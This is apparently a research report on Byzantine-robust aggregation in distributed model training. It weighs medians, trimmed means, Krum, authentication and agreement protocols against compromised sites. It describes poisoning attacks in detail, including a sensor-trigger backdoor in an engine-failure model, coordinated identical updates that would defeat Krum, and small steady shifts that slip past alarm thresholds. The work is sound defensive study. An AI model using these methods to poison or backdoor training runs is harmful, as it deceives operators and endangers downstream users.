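Many researchers test robust rules with the attack from *A Little Is Enough*, in which the attackers shift every weight by z standard deviations from the mean. Baruch and colleagues give a formula for z. The attackers want their value to become the median, so they need enough honest workers on the far side of it to make up a majority. With n workers, m of them corrupted, the number of honest workers they need is

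s = ⌊n/2 + 1⌋ − m

where the brackets mean rounding down. The attackers then set z at the point below which a fraction (n − s)/n of a normal distribution lies.

In Baruch and colleagues' example, 24 of 50 workers are corrupt. The attackers need two honest workers (s = 2), so the fraction is 0.96 and z is 1.75. With one attacker among four workers, s is also 2, but the fraction is one half. Half of a normal distribution lies below its mean, so z is zero and the attacker sends the mean itself.

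| Workers and attackers | Honest workers needed (s) | Fraction (n − s)/n | Attack strength z |
|---|---|---|---|
| (3,1) | 1 | 0.67 | 0.43 |
| (4,1) | 2 | 0.50 | 0 |
| (5,1) | 2 | 0.60 | 0.25 |
| (5,2) | 1 | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| (6,1) | 3 | 0.50 | 0 |
| (50,24) | 2 | 0.96 | 1.75 |

The formula gives zero for a single attacker in any group with an even number of workers, so the attacker sends the honest mean. An automated test would still run this attack and record that the defense had worked. With four sites, the attacker would help, because its value pulls the median closer to the honest mean.

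The attack is still weaker than it could be when the number of sites is odd. With three sites, the formula gives a shift of 0.43 standard deviations, while sending an extreme value can move the median by a full standard deviation.

Malkani left the zero-strength runs out of the averages and added a version of the attack with z fixed at 1. On the heart data, this version was the mildest attack on average, but the lowest accuracy at any honest hospital fell by 9.5 points under the median and 8.6 under the geometric median. It hardly changed under the plain average, which these robust rules were meant to improve on.

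This attack can also distort the comparison between missing data and attack damage. Malkani's attackers calculated the mean from all the honest updates, including the one the attacking hospital would otherwise have sent. The attack therefore restored some of the missing data, which changed the measured damage by up to 24.9 points, so the damage figures above exclude this attack.

### A backdoor in an engine monitor

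Mitra, Nipu and colleagues (2026), in *Robust and Personalized Federated Learning for Aircraft-Engine Prognostics*, studied a different kind of harm. Four participants, representing aircraft operators, each held NASA's simulated records of 50 jet engines run until failure. Together they trained a small network of 30,018 parameters to predict how many operating cycles an engine had left and whether it was close to failure.

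One participant planted a backdoor. In 30 percent of its training examples, it changed the latest reading from one temperature sensor to an unusually low value and labeled the engine as healthy. It then trained normally and sent the resulting update. To test the backdoor, the team put the same low reading into records of engines about to fail and counted how often the model classified them as healthy.

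Under plain averaging, the backdoor worked 94.9 percent of the time. On unaltered records, the model's typical error was 16.9 cycles, compared with 16.6 without an attack. Five runs are too few to rule out a small real difference, but accuracy alone would not have revealed the backdoor.

The team also tried cruder attacks, in which a participant multiplied its honest update by −10. The table shows the backdoor's success rate and, for the cruder attacks, the prediction error in cycles. Without an attacker, the error was 16 to 19 cycles under every rule shown.

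| Test | Plain average | Median | Trimmed mean | Krum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Backdoor success, one of four | 94.9% | 49.8% | 49.8% | 6.4% |
| Backdoor success, one of six | 45.8% | 11.6% | 18.2% | 3.4% |
| Error, one of four reversed | 84.0 | 25.8 | 25.8 | 23.8 |
| Error, two of four reversed | 84.0 | 84.0 | 84.0 | 24.0 |
| Error, two of six reversed | 84.0 | 37.3 | 84.0 | 20.6 |

The median and trimmed mean, which are the same rule with four participants, stopped the backdoor only about half the time. On harder data, from engines flying under six sets of operating conditions instead of one, the backdoor succeeded 92.6 percent of the time under this rule, compared with 99.9 percent under plain averaging and 16.1 percent under Krum.

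All these figures come from the best round of each run, which Mitra and colleagues picked using the test data. They did this for every rule, so the comparison is fair, but an operator who could not pick a round this way might see worse results.

### Why Krum survived two attackers out of four

No aggregation rule has any guarantee when two of four participants are Byzantine. The median and trimmed mean failed because, for many weights, both attackers' values fell on the same side of the honest ones, so one of the two middle values came from an attacker. Krum still kept the error at 24.0 cycles, about the same as with one attacker.

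This happened because each attacker calculated an honest update from its own data and multiplied it by −10, without coordinating with the other. Krum, which the team had set for one attacker, scored each update by its squared distance to its single nearest neighbor.

The two-weight example from earlier shows the effect. Suppose sites A and B honestly send (2, 1) and (4, 1), while C and D multiply their honest updates, (3, 2) and (5, 4), by −10 and send (−30, −20) and (−50, −40). The squared distance between A and B is 4, so each scores 4. Multiplying by −10 moves C and D ten times as far apart, which raises the squared distance between them from 8 to 800, so each scores 800. Krum therefore returns an honest update.

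The two attackers could have defeated Krum by agreeing to send the same vector, because identical vectors would have scored zero and Krum would have selected one of them. The result therefore shows only that Krum withstood two attackers who did not coordinate, and an operator should not count on it against one attacker who controls both sites.

Results also varied a lot between runs, which the average doesn't show. Mitra and colleagues suggest in one place that Krum sometimes picked an attacker, and in another that it sometimes picked an honest participant whose update suited the test data badly. The second explanation fits the numbers better. Krum's results with one attacker were almost the same (four runs near 19 cycles and one near 41), and an attacker's update would probably have pushed the error much higher.

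With two attackers among six participants, the trimmed mean failed because it was set to drop only one value from each end. The median, which tolerates that many attackers, did not collapse completely, but its error was still more than twice as high as without an attack.

Krum's success against the backdoor also calls for caution, because the attacker made no effort to disguise the poisoned update and it stood out by its distance from the others. Mitra and colleagues do not claim that Krum would stop an attacker who adapts to it. They cite another attack that poisons only a few critical layers and reached success rates of up to 97 percent while evading Multi-Krum and the trimmed mean.

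### How much does this say about language models?

Some of these results follow from arithmetic and hold for a model of any size. A site with most of the weight controls a weighted median, and if Krum scores each update by its distance to only one neighbor, it will select one of two identical malicious updates.

The measured losses generalize much less well. Hospitals treat different patients, so losing one removes information that the others do not have. A developer that shuffles its training data across sites would mostly lose computing power when it lost a site, so missing data should do far less harm than in Malkani's tests.

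Attacks could well do more damage in DiLoCo, however, because honest participants in the engine study seem to have agreed with one another much more than DiLoCo's sites do. One method Mitra and colleagues tried links participants whose updates have a cosine similarity of at least 0.5. With no attacker, it put all four participants in a single group in every round after a short warm-up. The similarities measured between language models' outer gradients were about 0.3 at most. This lower agreement leaves an attacker more room, so the engine results may overstate how well the median would work in DiLoCo.

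As of early December 2026, there appears to be no published test that attacks a language-model run in which two to five sites exchange gradients or outer gradients. A few experiments come close:

- *Hail to the Thief* (2025) has the right number of participants. Four copies of a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained together, one of them malicious, and in one attack on math problems the honest models picked up the planted behavior about 90 percent of the time. But this was reinforcement learning on an existing model, and the participants exchanged written answers instead of updates, so there was nothing for a median or Krum to combine.
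- Malinovsky, Demidovich and Richtárik (2026), in *Byzantine-Robust Muon*, attacked the training of a 38-million-parameter language model on simple stories. Two of nine workers were Byzantine, which is close to the one-in-five share of a five-site run. The geometric median had nine updates to compare, though, including seven honest ones.
- *SENTINEL* (2026) used a 600-million-parameter language model spread over 128 workers, with eight copies of each stage of a pipeline and two of the eight corrupted. It tested a method for detecting and banning bad workers. Some noise attacks that badly disrupted training when they hit the intermediate results passed between stages had little effect when they hit gradients.

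*Hail to the Thief* considers only the fraction of participants that are malicious, so it treats one attacker among four as equivalent to two among eight. This is reasonable when all participants' answers are pooled, but not for rules that compare updates. The 2017 version of Krum, for example, uses one neighbor in the first case and four in the second. For the same reason, the nine-worker result cannot replace a test with five sites.

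A researcher could run a direct test without a frontier budget by repeating the original DiLoCo experiments, which used a small model, with three, four or five workers instead of eight. The attacker would need to know the aggregation rule and adapt to it, and each attacked run would need a control run without the attacker's data.

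## What does a robust rule cost when every site is honest?

A robust rule alters every round of training, even when no site misbehaves. Each honest update contains both signal and noise, and averaging more updates reduces the noise. A rule that discards or down-weights honest updates loses some of this noise reduction. The rule's clean cost is this loss compared with the plain average.

### How much averaging each rule gives up

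Statisticians measure how much data a robust rule wastes by its relative efficiency, which is the variance of the plain average divided by the variance of the rule's output. A rule with 74 percent efficiency is as noisy as a plain average of 74 percent of the data.

We can calculate exactly how much precision is lost by using the median of three sites. Suppose each site's value for a weight is the true gradient plus independent, normally distributed noise with variance 1. The plain average then has variance 1/3.

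1. With normal noise, the average of the three values is independent of how they are arranged around it. The median's variance is therefore 1/3 plus the mean squared gap between the median and the average.
2. The three deviations from the average add up to zero, so a point in a plane can represent them. If the point lies at distance r from the center, the deviations are √(2/3)·r times the cosines of three angles 120 degrees apart. All directions are equally likely, and r² averages 2.
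3. The median's deviation is the one closest to zero. It equals √(2/3)·r·sin ψ, up to sign, where ψ is equally likely to lie anywhere between −30 and 30 degrees. Over that range sin²ψ averages 0.0865.
4. The mean squared gap is (2/3) × 2 × 0.0865 = 0.115, so the median's variance is 0.333 + 0.115 = 0.449. The exact value is 1 − √3/π.

For three values, the median has a variance of 0.449 and the mean 0.333, so the median's efficiency is 74 percent. A table in the National Bureau of Standards' *Miscellaneous Studies in Probability and Statistics* (1964) also gives 0.449 for three values, and gives 0.298 for the average of the middle two of four. For five values, the median's variance is 0.287. The variance of the trimmed mean of five is 0.227. Calculating it also requires knowing how the three middle values vary together, which *Tables of Expected Values of Order Statistics and Products of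 Order Statistics* (Teichroew, 1956) covers.

| Rule | Relative efficiency | Equivalent number of averaged sites |
|---|---|---|
| Median of three | 74% | 2.2 |
| Trimmed mean (or median) of four | 84% | 3.4 |
| Trimmed mean of five, f = 1 | 88% | 4.4 |
| Median of five | 70% | 3.5 |
| Multi-Krum of five, averaging four | about 80% | 4 |
| Krum of five | about 20% | 1 |

With five sites, the trimmed mean drops the highest and lowest values for each weight and averages the other three. This does better than averaging three sites chosen at random, because the dropped values help determine which three are in the middle.

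Krum returns one site's update and discards the others. El-Mhamdi, Guerraoui and Rouault (2019) note in *Fast and Robust Distributed Learning in High Dimension* that this can slow training to 1/n of the speed of plain averaging. Choosing the most central update would recover some of that speed in a model with very few weights, but with millions of weights, all the honest updates are about equally far from the true gradient, so the choice hardly helps. Multi-Krum's efficiency depends on its settings. With the smaller default of n − f − 2 updates, which El-Mhamdi and colleagues also use, it is about 40 percent at five sites.

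Some robust rules may give almost the same result as plain averaging when every site is honest. Centered clipping returns exactly the plain average if its radius is large enough to leave every update unclipped. The geometric median is also close to the average when the sites' noise is independent, equally large and spread over many weights. With three sites, the updates then form a nearly equilateral triangle, whose center is both the average and the geometric median. This approximation fails if one site is much noisier than the others or holds different data.

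Statisticians also use the Hodges-Lehmann estimator, the median of all pairwise averages, which is about 95 percent efficient in large samples. *Investigation of finite-sample properties of robust location and scale estimators* (Park, Kim and Wang, 2019) gives formulas for how many bad values it tolerates. If each value is also paired with itself, the estimator tolerates one bad value among four or five but none among three.

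The median's efficiency falls toward 64 percent as the number of values grows, according to *The Asymptotics of Wide Remedians* (2024), so a small group loses less efficiency by using the median than a large one does. An operator with fifty sites and one suspected attacker could instead use a trimmed mean that drops one value from each end, which would lose very little efficiency.

Theoretical work often omits this kind of loss. *Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning* (2018) seeks rules whose only loss is "a price that is unavoidable", judged by how quickly the error shrinks as the data grows. The median and the plain average can improve at the same rate even if one of them always needs a third more data to reach the same error.

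### What the loss means for training

Losing efficiency has much the same effect as using a smaller batch. How much that matters depends on the critical batch size, which is roughly the size at which a batch's gradient contains as much noise as signal. Doubling the batch nearly halves the number of steps needed below that size, but saves few steps far above it, where noise is no longer the main obstacle.

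In a simple model of training with a well-chosen step size, the number of steps is proportional to 1 + N/S. S and N are again the squared lengths of the signal and the noise, but now in the combined gradient. A robust rule divides N by its efficiency and does not change S. The table shows how many more steps a run would need.

| Rule | Batch a tenth of critical size | Batch at critical size | Batch ten times critical size |
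|---|---|---|---|
| Median of three | 31% | 17% | 3% |
| Trimmed mean of four | 18% | 10% | 2% |
| Trimmed mean of five, f = 1 | 12% | 7% | 1% |
| Median of five | 39% | 22% | 4% |
| Krum of five | 364% | 200% | 36% |

AdamW and changing learning rates complicate real training, but the pattern should hold. A run near its critical batch size would need about a sixth more computation with the median of three. A run far above that size would need little extra, although it already uses computation inefficiently.

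The same model gives a rough estimate for DiLoCo. If outer gradients from three sites have a cosine similarity of 0.3, the median would need about 15 percent more rounds than the average. At 0.1, it would need about 26 percent more.

### When the noise is lopsided

The efficiency figures assume normally distributed noise. If the noise is equally likely to take any value within a range, the National Bureau of Standards table implies that the median of three is only 56 percent efficient. Frequent extreme values raise the median's efficiency and can make it more precise than the average.

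Skewed noise causes a different problem, because it biases the median. Suppose the model uses a certain weight only when it reads one rare word, which appears in 10 percent of the sites' batches. The weight's gradient is 1 when the word appears and 0 otherwise, so the average gradient is 0.1. The median of three sites is 1 only if the word appears at two or more of them, which happens 2.8 percent of the time. The median therefore trains this weight at 28 percent of the speed that averaging would. For a word that appears in 1 percent of batches, the figure is 3 percent.

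Larger batches reduce this bias, but training for longer does not average it away. Combining many examples makes a batch's noise more symmetric, so quadrupling an already large batch cuts the bias to about a quarter while only halving the noise. Frontier batches contain millions of tokens, so the bias should be small for common words, but it might not be for rare names or languages.

### Clean results from hospitals and language models

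Malkani found that, with no attacker, replacing the plain average with Krum lowered the score from 82.0 to 69.0 on the breast cancer data and from 49.6 to 23.2 on the skin data. On the breast cancer data, Krum selected the smallest region, which had 40 training patients, more than four times as often as an even rotation would have. Centered clipping stayed within 0.2 points of the plain average on both datasets. The median scored 2.8 points below the plain average on the breast cancer data and 5.3 points below it on the skin data.

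Part of these losses comes from differences between hospitals. On the skin data, the median gave the largest center about half the influence it would have had under equal weighting, because its updates were unusual. A larger batch would not restore that influence. Discounting an unusual participant can also help. On the heart data, the median beat the plain average by 1.9 points, and the hospital it discounted most had only 30 training patients. Shuffling data across sites should remove most of both the harm and the benefit of this discounting, leaving mainly the loss from noise.

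There is little evidence from language models. Horoi, Thérien and colleagues (2026), in *Can Model Merging Improve Aggregation in DiLoCo?*, replaced DiLoCo's average with existing methods for combining separately trained models. They used eight honest workers, a 178-million-parameter model and, for this comparison, an outer optimizer without momentum. The plain average reached a validation loss of 2.990.

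The method most like a robust rule was TIES, which prunes small entries from the updates and then, for each model weight, averages only the updates whose sign wins a vote in which larger entries count more. Its loss was 2.997, so it made the model only slightly worse when every site was honest. But this was with the lightest pruning tested, and heavier pruning made the model worse. Horoi and colleagues suggest that TIES did well because its output was close to the plain average. TIES is also not a safe defense, because one enormous update can decide the vote.

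Another method, Iso-C, beat the average with a loss of 2.929. It combines the updates first and then evens out the strength of the directions in each weight matrix, so a Byzantine site can still corrupt the input to the second step. An operator could perhaps apply the same step after a median and recover some of the performance that the median loses when every site is honest. Horoi and colleagues did not test a median, a trimmed mean or Krum, and no published work appears to measure how much performance these rules lose in a DiLoCo run with two to five sites, all of them honest.

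### Choosing f

Raising f protects against more attackers and increases the clean cost. Yang, Shi and Li (2025), in *On the Tension between Byzantine Robustness and No-Attack Accuracy in Distributed Learning*, proved that a rule's worst-case error with no attackers grows with the number of attackers it can tolerate. *Trade-off in Estimating the Number of Byzantine Clients in Federated Learning* extended this to any true number of attackers. If the operator plans for f̂ attackers and there are really f, with f no greater than f̂, the robustness coefficient of any rule is at least

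f̂ / (n − f − f̂)

Planning for too few not only voids the guarantee but can also make the training loss grow without limit. With three or four sites, the operator can choose only between f̂ = 0, the plain average, and f̂ = 1. With five, there is a real choice:

| True number of attackers | Planned for one | Planned for two |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.25 | 0.67 |
| 1 | 0.33 | 1 |
| 2 | No guarantee | 2 |

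The trimmed mean reaches every value in this table. Planning for two compromised sites instead of one also lowers its efficiency on clean data from 88 to 70 percent, because the trimmed mean then becomes the median. The operator accepts this loss on every round in exchange for protection against a second compromised site. This makes most sense if one break-in could easily lead to another, for example through shared software, although the two sites then arguably count as one participant.

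An experiment in the same paper shows that underestimating the number of attackers can lower accuracy far more than overestimating it. The experiment trained an image classifier across 16 participants with a trimmed mean. When the participants held similar data and none was Byzantine, planning for one attacker lowered accuracy from 80.2 to 79.5 percent, and planning for seven lowered it to 77.9 percent. When four participants sent random noise, accuracy was 25.7 percent with a plan for three attackers and 75.8 percent with a plan for four. Overestimating did much more damage when the data differed sharply, as planning for seven attackers when there were none lowered accuracy from 65.6 to 43.4 percent.

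A small coefficient does not by itself ensure good results on clean data, so the operator has to look at the particular rule as well as its guarantee. Ruan and colleagues proved that their error bound is tight using two honest workers, no attackers and an artificial rule that computes the correct average and then moves away from it as far as the coefficient allows.

### Using a robust rule as an alarm

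The aggregator could instead apply the plain average and compute a robust result only for comparison. If the two differ by more than a threshold T, it raises an alarm. Training loses no statistical efficiency as long as there is no alarm. The aggregator still needs every site's separate update, so this does not reduce communication.

When three honest sites have equal, normally distributed noise, the ratio of the squared gap between the median and the average to the mean squared distance of the updates from their average is typically about 0.17. If one update is enormous, the ratio rises to 0.5. With millions of weights, the ratio should vary little between ordinary rounds, which would make a crude attack easy to spot. Real noise is less regular, so the operator would have to set T from rounds it trusts. With two sites the alarm is useless because the median and the average are the same.

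The alarm also limits the damage from a single round. While it is silent, the average lies within T of the robust result, and the robust result lies within its own guaranteed distance of the honest average. The error is therefore at most

T + √(κ × honest spread)

An attacker can use that allowance in every round. Small shifts are especially hard to catch this way. If a compromised site adds a shift much smaller than the noise, its value is still the median about a third of the time, so the median moves by a third of the shift on average. The plain average moves by the same amount, so the gap between them barely changes. Tracking each site's deviation over many rounds would reveal a steady shift more reliably, but an honest site with unusual data would also deviate steadily.

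The operator has to decide in advance how to respond to an alarm. If the aggregator checks before applying an update, it can hold that round and have the sites repeat it. If alarms are as rare as the suspicious steps in the Gemini 2.5 run, repeating those rounds adds far less than the 7 to 17 percent that a trimmed mean of five or a median of three might add near the critical batch size. Switching to the robust result for the flagged round avoids that delay, provided the rule's conditions hold.

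After a repeated alarm, or evidence of a slow push, the operator must stop the run, find the last copy of the model and optimizer state that it trusts, and discard everything since. A low threshold brings more false alarms and lets a Byzantine site stall the run by triggering them deliberately, but a high one allows more damage before anyone investigates, and the operator may then have to discard weeks of honest work.

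## Does any aggregation rule do better than authenticating the sites?

Authentication and robust aggregation stop different attackers, so neither replaces the other. An operator can take a plain average of authenticated updates, use a robust rule without authentication, or apply a robust rule to authenticated updates. The best choice depends on whether the attacker controls a link, a site or the aggregator.

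### An attacker on the link

If an attacker alters an authenticated update on its way to the aggregator, the check fails, and the aggregator discards the update and asks the site to send it again. Once an intact copy arrives, the plain average is exactly what it would have been without the attack, whether there are two sites or fifty. A tag or signature adds only a few dozen bytes to an update of many gigabytes and does not change the update's values.

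An attacker could record a genuine update and send it again in a later round, so the authentication tag should cover the update, the round number and, in Decoupled DiLoCo, the fragment of the model. Lamport, Shostak and Pease recommended sequence numbers for the same reason in *The Byzantine Generals Problem* (1982). The weights that the aggregator sends back also need authentication. A robust aggregation rule can't protect them, because each site receives only one version and has nothing to compare it with.

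A robust rule without authentication treats an altered update like one from a Byzantine site. With three sites, the trimmed mean limits the error if the attacker can alter updates on only one link, but not if it can alter them on two, because it then controls two of the three updates. Altering all three may not be much harder, since every update passes through the aggregator's network connection.

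An attacker on the links can also spread its changes across the sites' updates. *Generalized Byzantine-tolerant SGD* (2018) studies attackers who alter some values in many updates instead of corrupting a few updates completely. Suppose the attacker changes the first third of site A's update, the second third of B's and the last third of C's. For every weight, two of the three values are unaltered, so the coordinate-wise median stays between them. Krum returns one site's whole update, so its output contains altered values whichever site it picks.

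Neither tool can recover a message that never arrives. The aggregator can detect the absence only when a deadline passes, and Lamport and colleagues note that deadlines require a known maximum delay and roughly synchronized clocks. A system like the one in *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* then continues without the missing site. If every site is honest, this loses some work but can't poison the model.

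It is less clear how much a run can lose this way. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) describes DiLoCo-style methods as robust when only some replicas can average at a given point. *Factored Gossip DiLoCo* (2026) warns that ignoring failures risks instability, because DiLoCo relies on successful synchronization to reset the disagreement between replicas. Both could be right, because random failures rarely hit the same site many times in a row, whereas an attacker can cut off one site for as long as it likes.

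### An attacker inside a site

A compromised site's messages pass authentication, so the attacker still controls the plain average however many sites participate. The operator can use the signature to identify and remove the site that sent the update, but only after someone has noticed the damage.

A robust rule limits the damage if there are at least three sites. With two, it gives no guarantee, even with authentication. This protection also depends on each site having only one vote. If nothing ties a message to its sender, one compromised site out of five could send updates in the names of two others and control three of the five votes. For this reason, *Collaborative Learning in the Jungle* (El-Mhamdi, Farhadkhani and colleagues, 2020) assumes that honest machines can authenticate the source of every message.

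Dedicated cables can identify a sender without cryptography, as long as nobody tampers with them. A robust rule "without authentication" therefore only makes sense if the operator trusts its cables or some other part of the network to identify which site sent each message.

### Who runs the rule?

Blanchard and colleagues assumed a reliable aggregator when they introduced Krum, and *Unified Breakdown Analysis for Byzantine Robust Gossip* (2024) notes that later work on robust rules has mostly kept this assumption. An attacker who controls the aggregator can ignore the rule. The sites will accept whatever weights the attacker sends, even if they check the signature, because the attacker has the aggregator's key.

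The honest sites can catch a false result if the aggregator has to forward every site's signed update along with the result. Each site verifies the signatures, applies the agreed rule and compares its answer with the aggregator's. The aggregator cannot invent an update, because it does not hold any site's key. It can still leave one out, so the sites should also compare which updates they received. Without signatures, the aggregator could send each site made-up updates that match a made-up result, and the check would not detect it.

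Repeating the aggregation at every site takes little computation, but it adds network traffic. In butterfly all-reduce, each of n sites averages one nth of the vector and sends its part to the others, so each site sends 2(n − 1)/n times the size of an update. If every site instead sends its whole update to every other site, it sends n − 1 times the size of an update. That is n/2 times as much traffic, or 1.5 times as much for three sites and 2.5 for five, but 25 for fifty.

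*Secure Distributed Training at Scale* (Gorbunov, Borzunov and colleagues, 2021) describes a way to check a butterfly aggregator without this traffic, designed for hundreds of peers. Each peer uses centered clipping to aggregate its part of the vector, and the output is the point where the clipped differences add up to zero. Once the peers have committed to their results, they draw a random direction together, and each announces how far its own clipped difference extends in that direction. If the aggregator computed its part correctly, these numbers also add up to zero. Three to five sites could use this check, but repeating the whole calculation is simpler.

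Another option is to run the aggregator on several machines. *Fast Machine Learning with Byzantine Workers and Servers* (2019) uses at least 3f + 1 copies to tolerate f Byzantine ones, so tolerating one takes at least four. If one administrator can log in to all four, an attacker who steals that administrator's credentials controls them all. Anyone who checks others' work also has to prove who they are. *SENTINEL*, which uses trusted machines to check a pipeline's workers, makes this point about letting volunteers do the checking.

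The table compares the designs, using the trimmed mean as the robust rule. Each number is the largest possible error relative to the square root of the honest spread. "No effect" means the attacker cannot change the result as long as intact messages eventually arrive, and "no limit" means the attacker can change it by any amount.

| Attack | Design | 2 sites | 3 sites | 4 sites | 5 sites |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
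| Altering one site's updates on the link | Average with authentication | No effect | No effect | No effect | No effect |
| | Rule alone | No limit | 1.00 | 0.71 | 0.58 |
| | Both | No effect | No effect | No effect | No effect |
| Altering all sites' updates on the links | Average with authentication | No effect | No effect | No effect | No effect |
| | Rule alone | No limit | No limit | No limit | No limit |
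| | Both | No effect | No effect | No effect | No effect |
| Controlling one site | Average with authentication | No limit | No limit | No limit | No limit |
| | Rule alone | No limit | 1.00 | 0.71 | 0.58 |
| | Both | No limit | 1.00 | 0.71 | 0.58 |
| Controlling the aggregator, sites do not check | Any of the three | No limit | No limit | No limit | No limit |
| Controlling the aggregator, sites repeat its work | Average with authentication, or both | No effect | No effect | No effect | No effect |
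| | Rule alone | No limit | No limit | No limit | No limit |

If an operator already authenticates its sites, adding a robust rule changes the result only when at least three sites participate and an attacker controls one of them. Adding authentication to a robust rule helps in every other case where protection is possible. It also keeps an attack on a link from counting toward the number of faults the rule can tolerate. With three sites, the rule alone can tolerate one compromised site or one altered link, but not both. With authentication, the aggregator rejects the altered message, so the rule only has to handle the compromised site.

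### Different messages to different sites

Organizations that share a training run may not want any one of them to operate the aggregator. Each site can instead send its update to all the others and apply the aggregation rule itself. A Byzantine site can then equivocate, which means sending different updates to different sites.

Suppose sites A and B honestly send 2 and 4 for some weight, while site C sends −100 to A and 100 to B. The median is 2 at site A and 4 at site B. The median keeps both results within the honest range, but the two copies of the model now differ. C can repeat this every round and push them further apart. Cambus, Melnyk and colleagues (2025) conclude in *Approximate Agreement Algorithms for Byzantine Collaborative Learning* that the sites need an agreement step as well as an aggregation rule.

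Lamport and colleagues proved that three participants cannot reliably agree using unsigned messages if one of them is Byzantine. Suppose C has to send an update to A and B, who can also tell each other what they received. If both A and B are honest, they must end up using the same update. If C is honest, every honest receiver must use the update that C sent. Now consider two cases:

1. C is honest and sends update u to both. B is Byzantine and tells A that C sent w.
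2. C is Byzantine and sends u to A and w to B. B is honest and tells A that C sent w.

In both cases, A receives u from C and a report from B that C sent w. In the first case A must use u, because C is honest. A can't tell the cases apart, so it must also use u in the second. In that second case, B receives w from C and hears from A that C sent u, so by the same reasoning B must use w. The two honest sites therefore use different updates. Further messages do not help if the Byzantine site lies consistently.

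Lamport and colleagues warn readers to be very suspicious of informal arguments like this one and refer them to the rigorous proof in *Reaching Agreement in the Presence of Faults* (Pease, Shostak and Lamport, 1980). Before that paper, people generally assumed that three processors were enough to tolerate one fault. With unsigned messages, tolerating f faults takes at least 3f + 1 participants, or four for one fault, even if the participants only need to agree approximately.

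Signatures solve the problem for three sites. In the first case, B cannot produce a copy of w with C's signature, so A ignores the report. In the second, A and B show each other what they received and find that C has signed two different updates for the same round. They both exclude C, and if there was only one Byzantine site, they can safely average their own updates. *Oracular Byzantine Reliable Broadcast* (2022) relies on the same kind of evidence, which nobody can produce against a participant that follows the protocol. However, an honest site will look Byzantine if it recomputes its update after a crash and signs a slightly different version.

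A message authentication code is not enough here because A and C share the key. A could have created the tag itself, so B cannot treat it as proof of what C sent. TLS has the same limitation. Both let the receiver verify who sent a message, but Lamport and colleagues' impossibility proof already assumes that the receiver knows this. Sites that authenticate only their connections therefore still need a fourth site.

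*Model-Consistent Byzantine-Resilient Decentralized Federated Learning for Collaborative Missions* (Li, Bhujel and colleagues, 2026) uses overlapping groups to prevent equivocation. With four sites, a site's update needs the support of three. Any two groups of three share at least two sites, and at least one of those is honest, so two conflicting updates cannot both gain enough support. In tests with 4 to 13 machines training small image classifiers, reaching agreement took little time compared with training.

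Using only three sites with signatures also requires deadlines. If C sends its update to A just before the deadline, A needs time to forward it to B, so Lamport and colleagues set a later deadline for forwarded messages. If messages can take arbitrarily long, the minimum returns to four sites, even when receivers can authenticate the sender.

### What agreement costs, and what it leaves open

El-Mhamdi and colleagues measured how much training slows without any trusted machine or known maximum delay. Their faster method needs at least 6f + 1 participants to tolerate f Byzantine ones, or seven sites to tolerate one. It slowed the training of image models by a factor of at most 1.7 when participants had similar data. The other method was more than ten times slower than ordinary training, but it needs only 3f + 1 participants, so it is the only one of the two that a run with four or five sites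 could use.

They looked for something weaker than exact agreement because they considered exact agreement too demanding for models with billions of weights. This is less of a problem with few sites. According to Cambus and colleagues, exact agreement with f Byzantine sites takes f + 1 rounds of messages when delays are predictable, so one Byzantine site requires only two rounds. Sites can also run the agreement on short fingerprints of their updates, called hashes, instead of the updates themselves. In Gorbunov and colleagues' protocol, each peer first signs and broadcasts a hash of its gradient, and the others ban any peer that signs contradictory hashes. The extra traffic does not depend on the model's size.

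Some other parts of these protocols work badly in small groups. Gorbunov and colleagues let any peer remove another, but the accuser must leave too, which discourages false accusations. Losing two peers matters little among hundreds, but with three sites it leaves one training alone. Cambus and colleagues' own method brings the sites within a factor of 2√d of the best achievable approximation to the honest geometric median, where d is the number of weights. For a model with 12 billion weights, that factor is about 219,000, so the guarantee is very weak.

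Sites can agree perfectly on a harmful update. If C signs one and sends it to everyone, all the sites will correctly agree that C sent it. Lamport and colleagues similarly note that agreement can ensure that every computer uses the same reading from a faulty sensor, but not that the reading is right. A signature establishes who sent an update, but the aggregation rule must still limit the harm the update can do. Without a trusted aggregator, a robust rule also needs signatures or a fourth site to ensure that everyone applies it to the same updates.

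### Can an attacker compromise just one site?

The guarantees for small groups mostly assume one bad site, but data centers owned by one company often share software and administrators, so one break-in may reach all of them. In Decoupled DiLoCo, the Pathways system allocates the machines and moves data between all the learners and the syncer. Taking over one program could therefore compromise every participant, as it could have in the Gemini 2.5 run.

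If one service stores the signing keys for every site, an attacker who breaks into it can sign updates in all their names. That defeats authentication and lets the attacker supply every update the robust rule aggregates. Keeping each site's key in separate hardware under separate administrators would strengthen both defenses.

Engineers who assess nuclear plants face a similar problem, because backup pumps may all fail for the same reason. The NRC, the US nuclear regulator, groups components that are likely to fail together because they share features such as a manufacturer, maintenance or environment. *An Application of a Modified Beta Factor Method* (Shorthill, Bao and colleagues, 2022) applies this kind of analysis to software. In the basic beta factor method, β is the fraction of a component's failures that affect the whole group.

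For training sites, β could be the fraction of break-ins that spread to every site. Suppose, for illustration, that each of three sites has a 2 percent chance of being compromised during a run. The chance that an attacker compromises exactly one site is then about 3 × (1 − β) × 2 percent, and the chance of compromising all three is about β × 2 percent.

| β | Exactly one site compromised | All three compromised | Share of incidents in which a rule can help |
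|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 5.4% | 0.2% | 96% |
| 0.5 | 3.0% | 1.0% | 75% |
| 0.9 | 0.6% | 1.8% | 25% |

Each site's risk is the same in every row, but a robust rule helps much less when β is high. An operator might therefore gain more from separating its sites' administrators and keys than from choosing a better rule. Separating them would reduce the chance of losing every site at once and make the assumption of one bad site more realistic.

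### When is the clean cost worth paying?

A robust rule pays for itself only if

p × L > C

where p is the probability that an attacker compromises exactly one site during the run, L is the loss that the rule would avert if that happened, and C is the clean cost. The break-even probability is C/L.

The losses in the table are made up and scaled so that the run's computing bill is 100. The clean costs come from the earlier estimates of extra training steps. In the first scenario, the attack would force the operator to repeat the run, and the rule averts 80 percent of that loss. In the second, a model with a backdoor would reach users and cause a loss of 1,000, but the rule averts only 20 percent of it because robust rules are less reliable against backdoors. In the third, ordinary monitoring catches the attack after half a percent of the run, so the rule can avert little loss.

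| Rule and batch size | Clean cost | Ruined run (L = 80) | Backdoor (L = 200) | Quickly caught (L = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median of three, at critical size | 17 | 21% | 8.5% | Never pays |
| Median of three, ten times critical size | 3 | 4% | 1.5% | Never pays |
| Trimmed mean of five, at critical size | 7 | 9% | 3.5% | Never pays |
| Trimmed mean of five, ten times critical size | 1 | 1% | 0.5% | Never pays |

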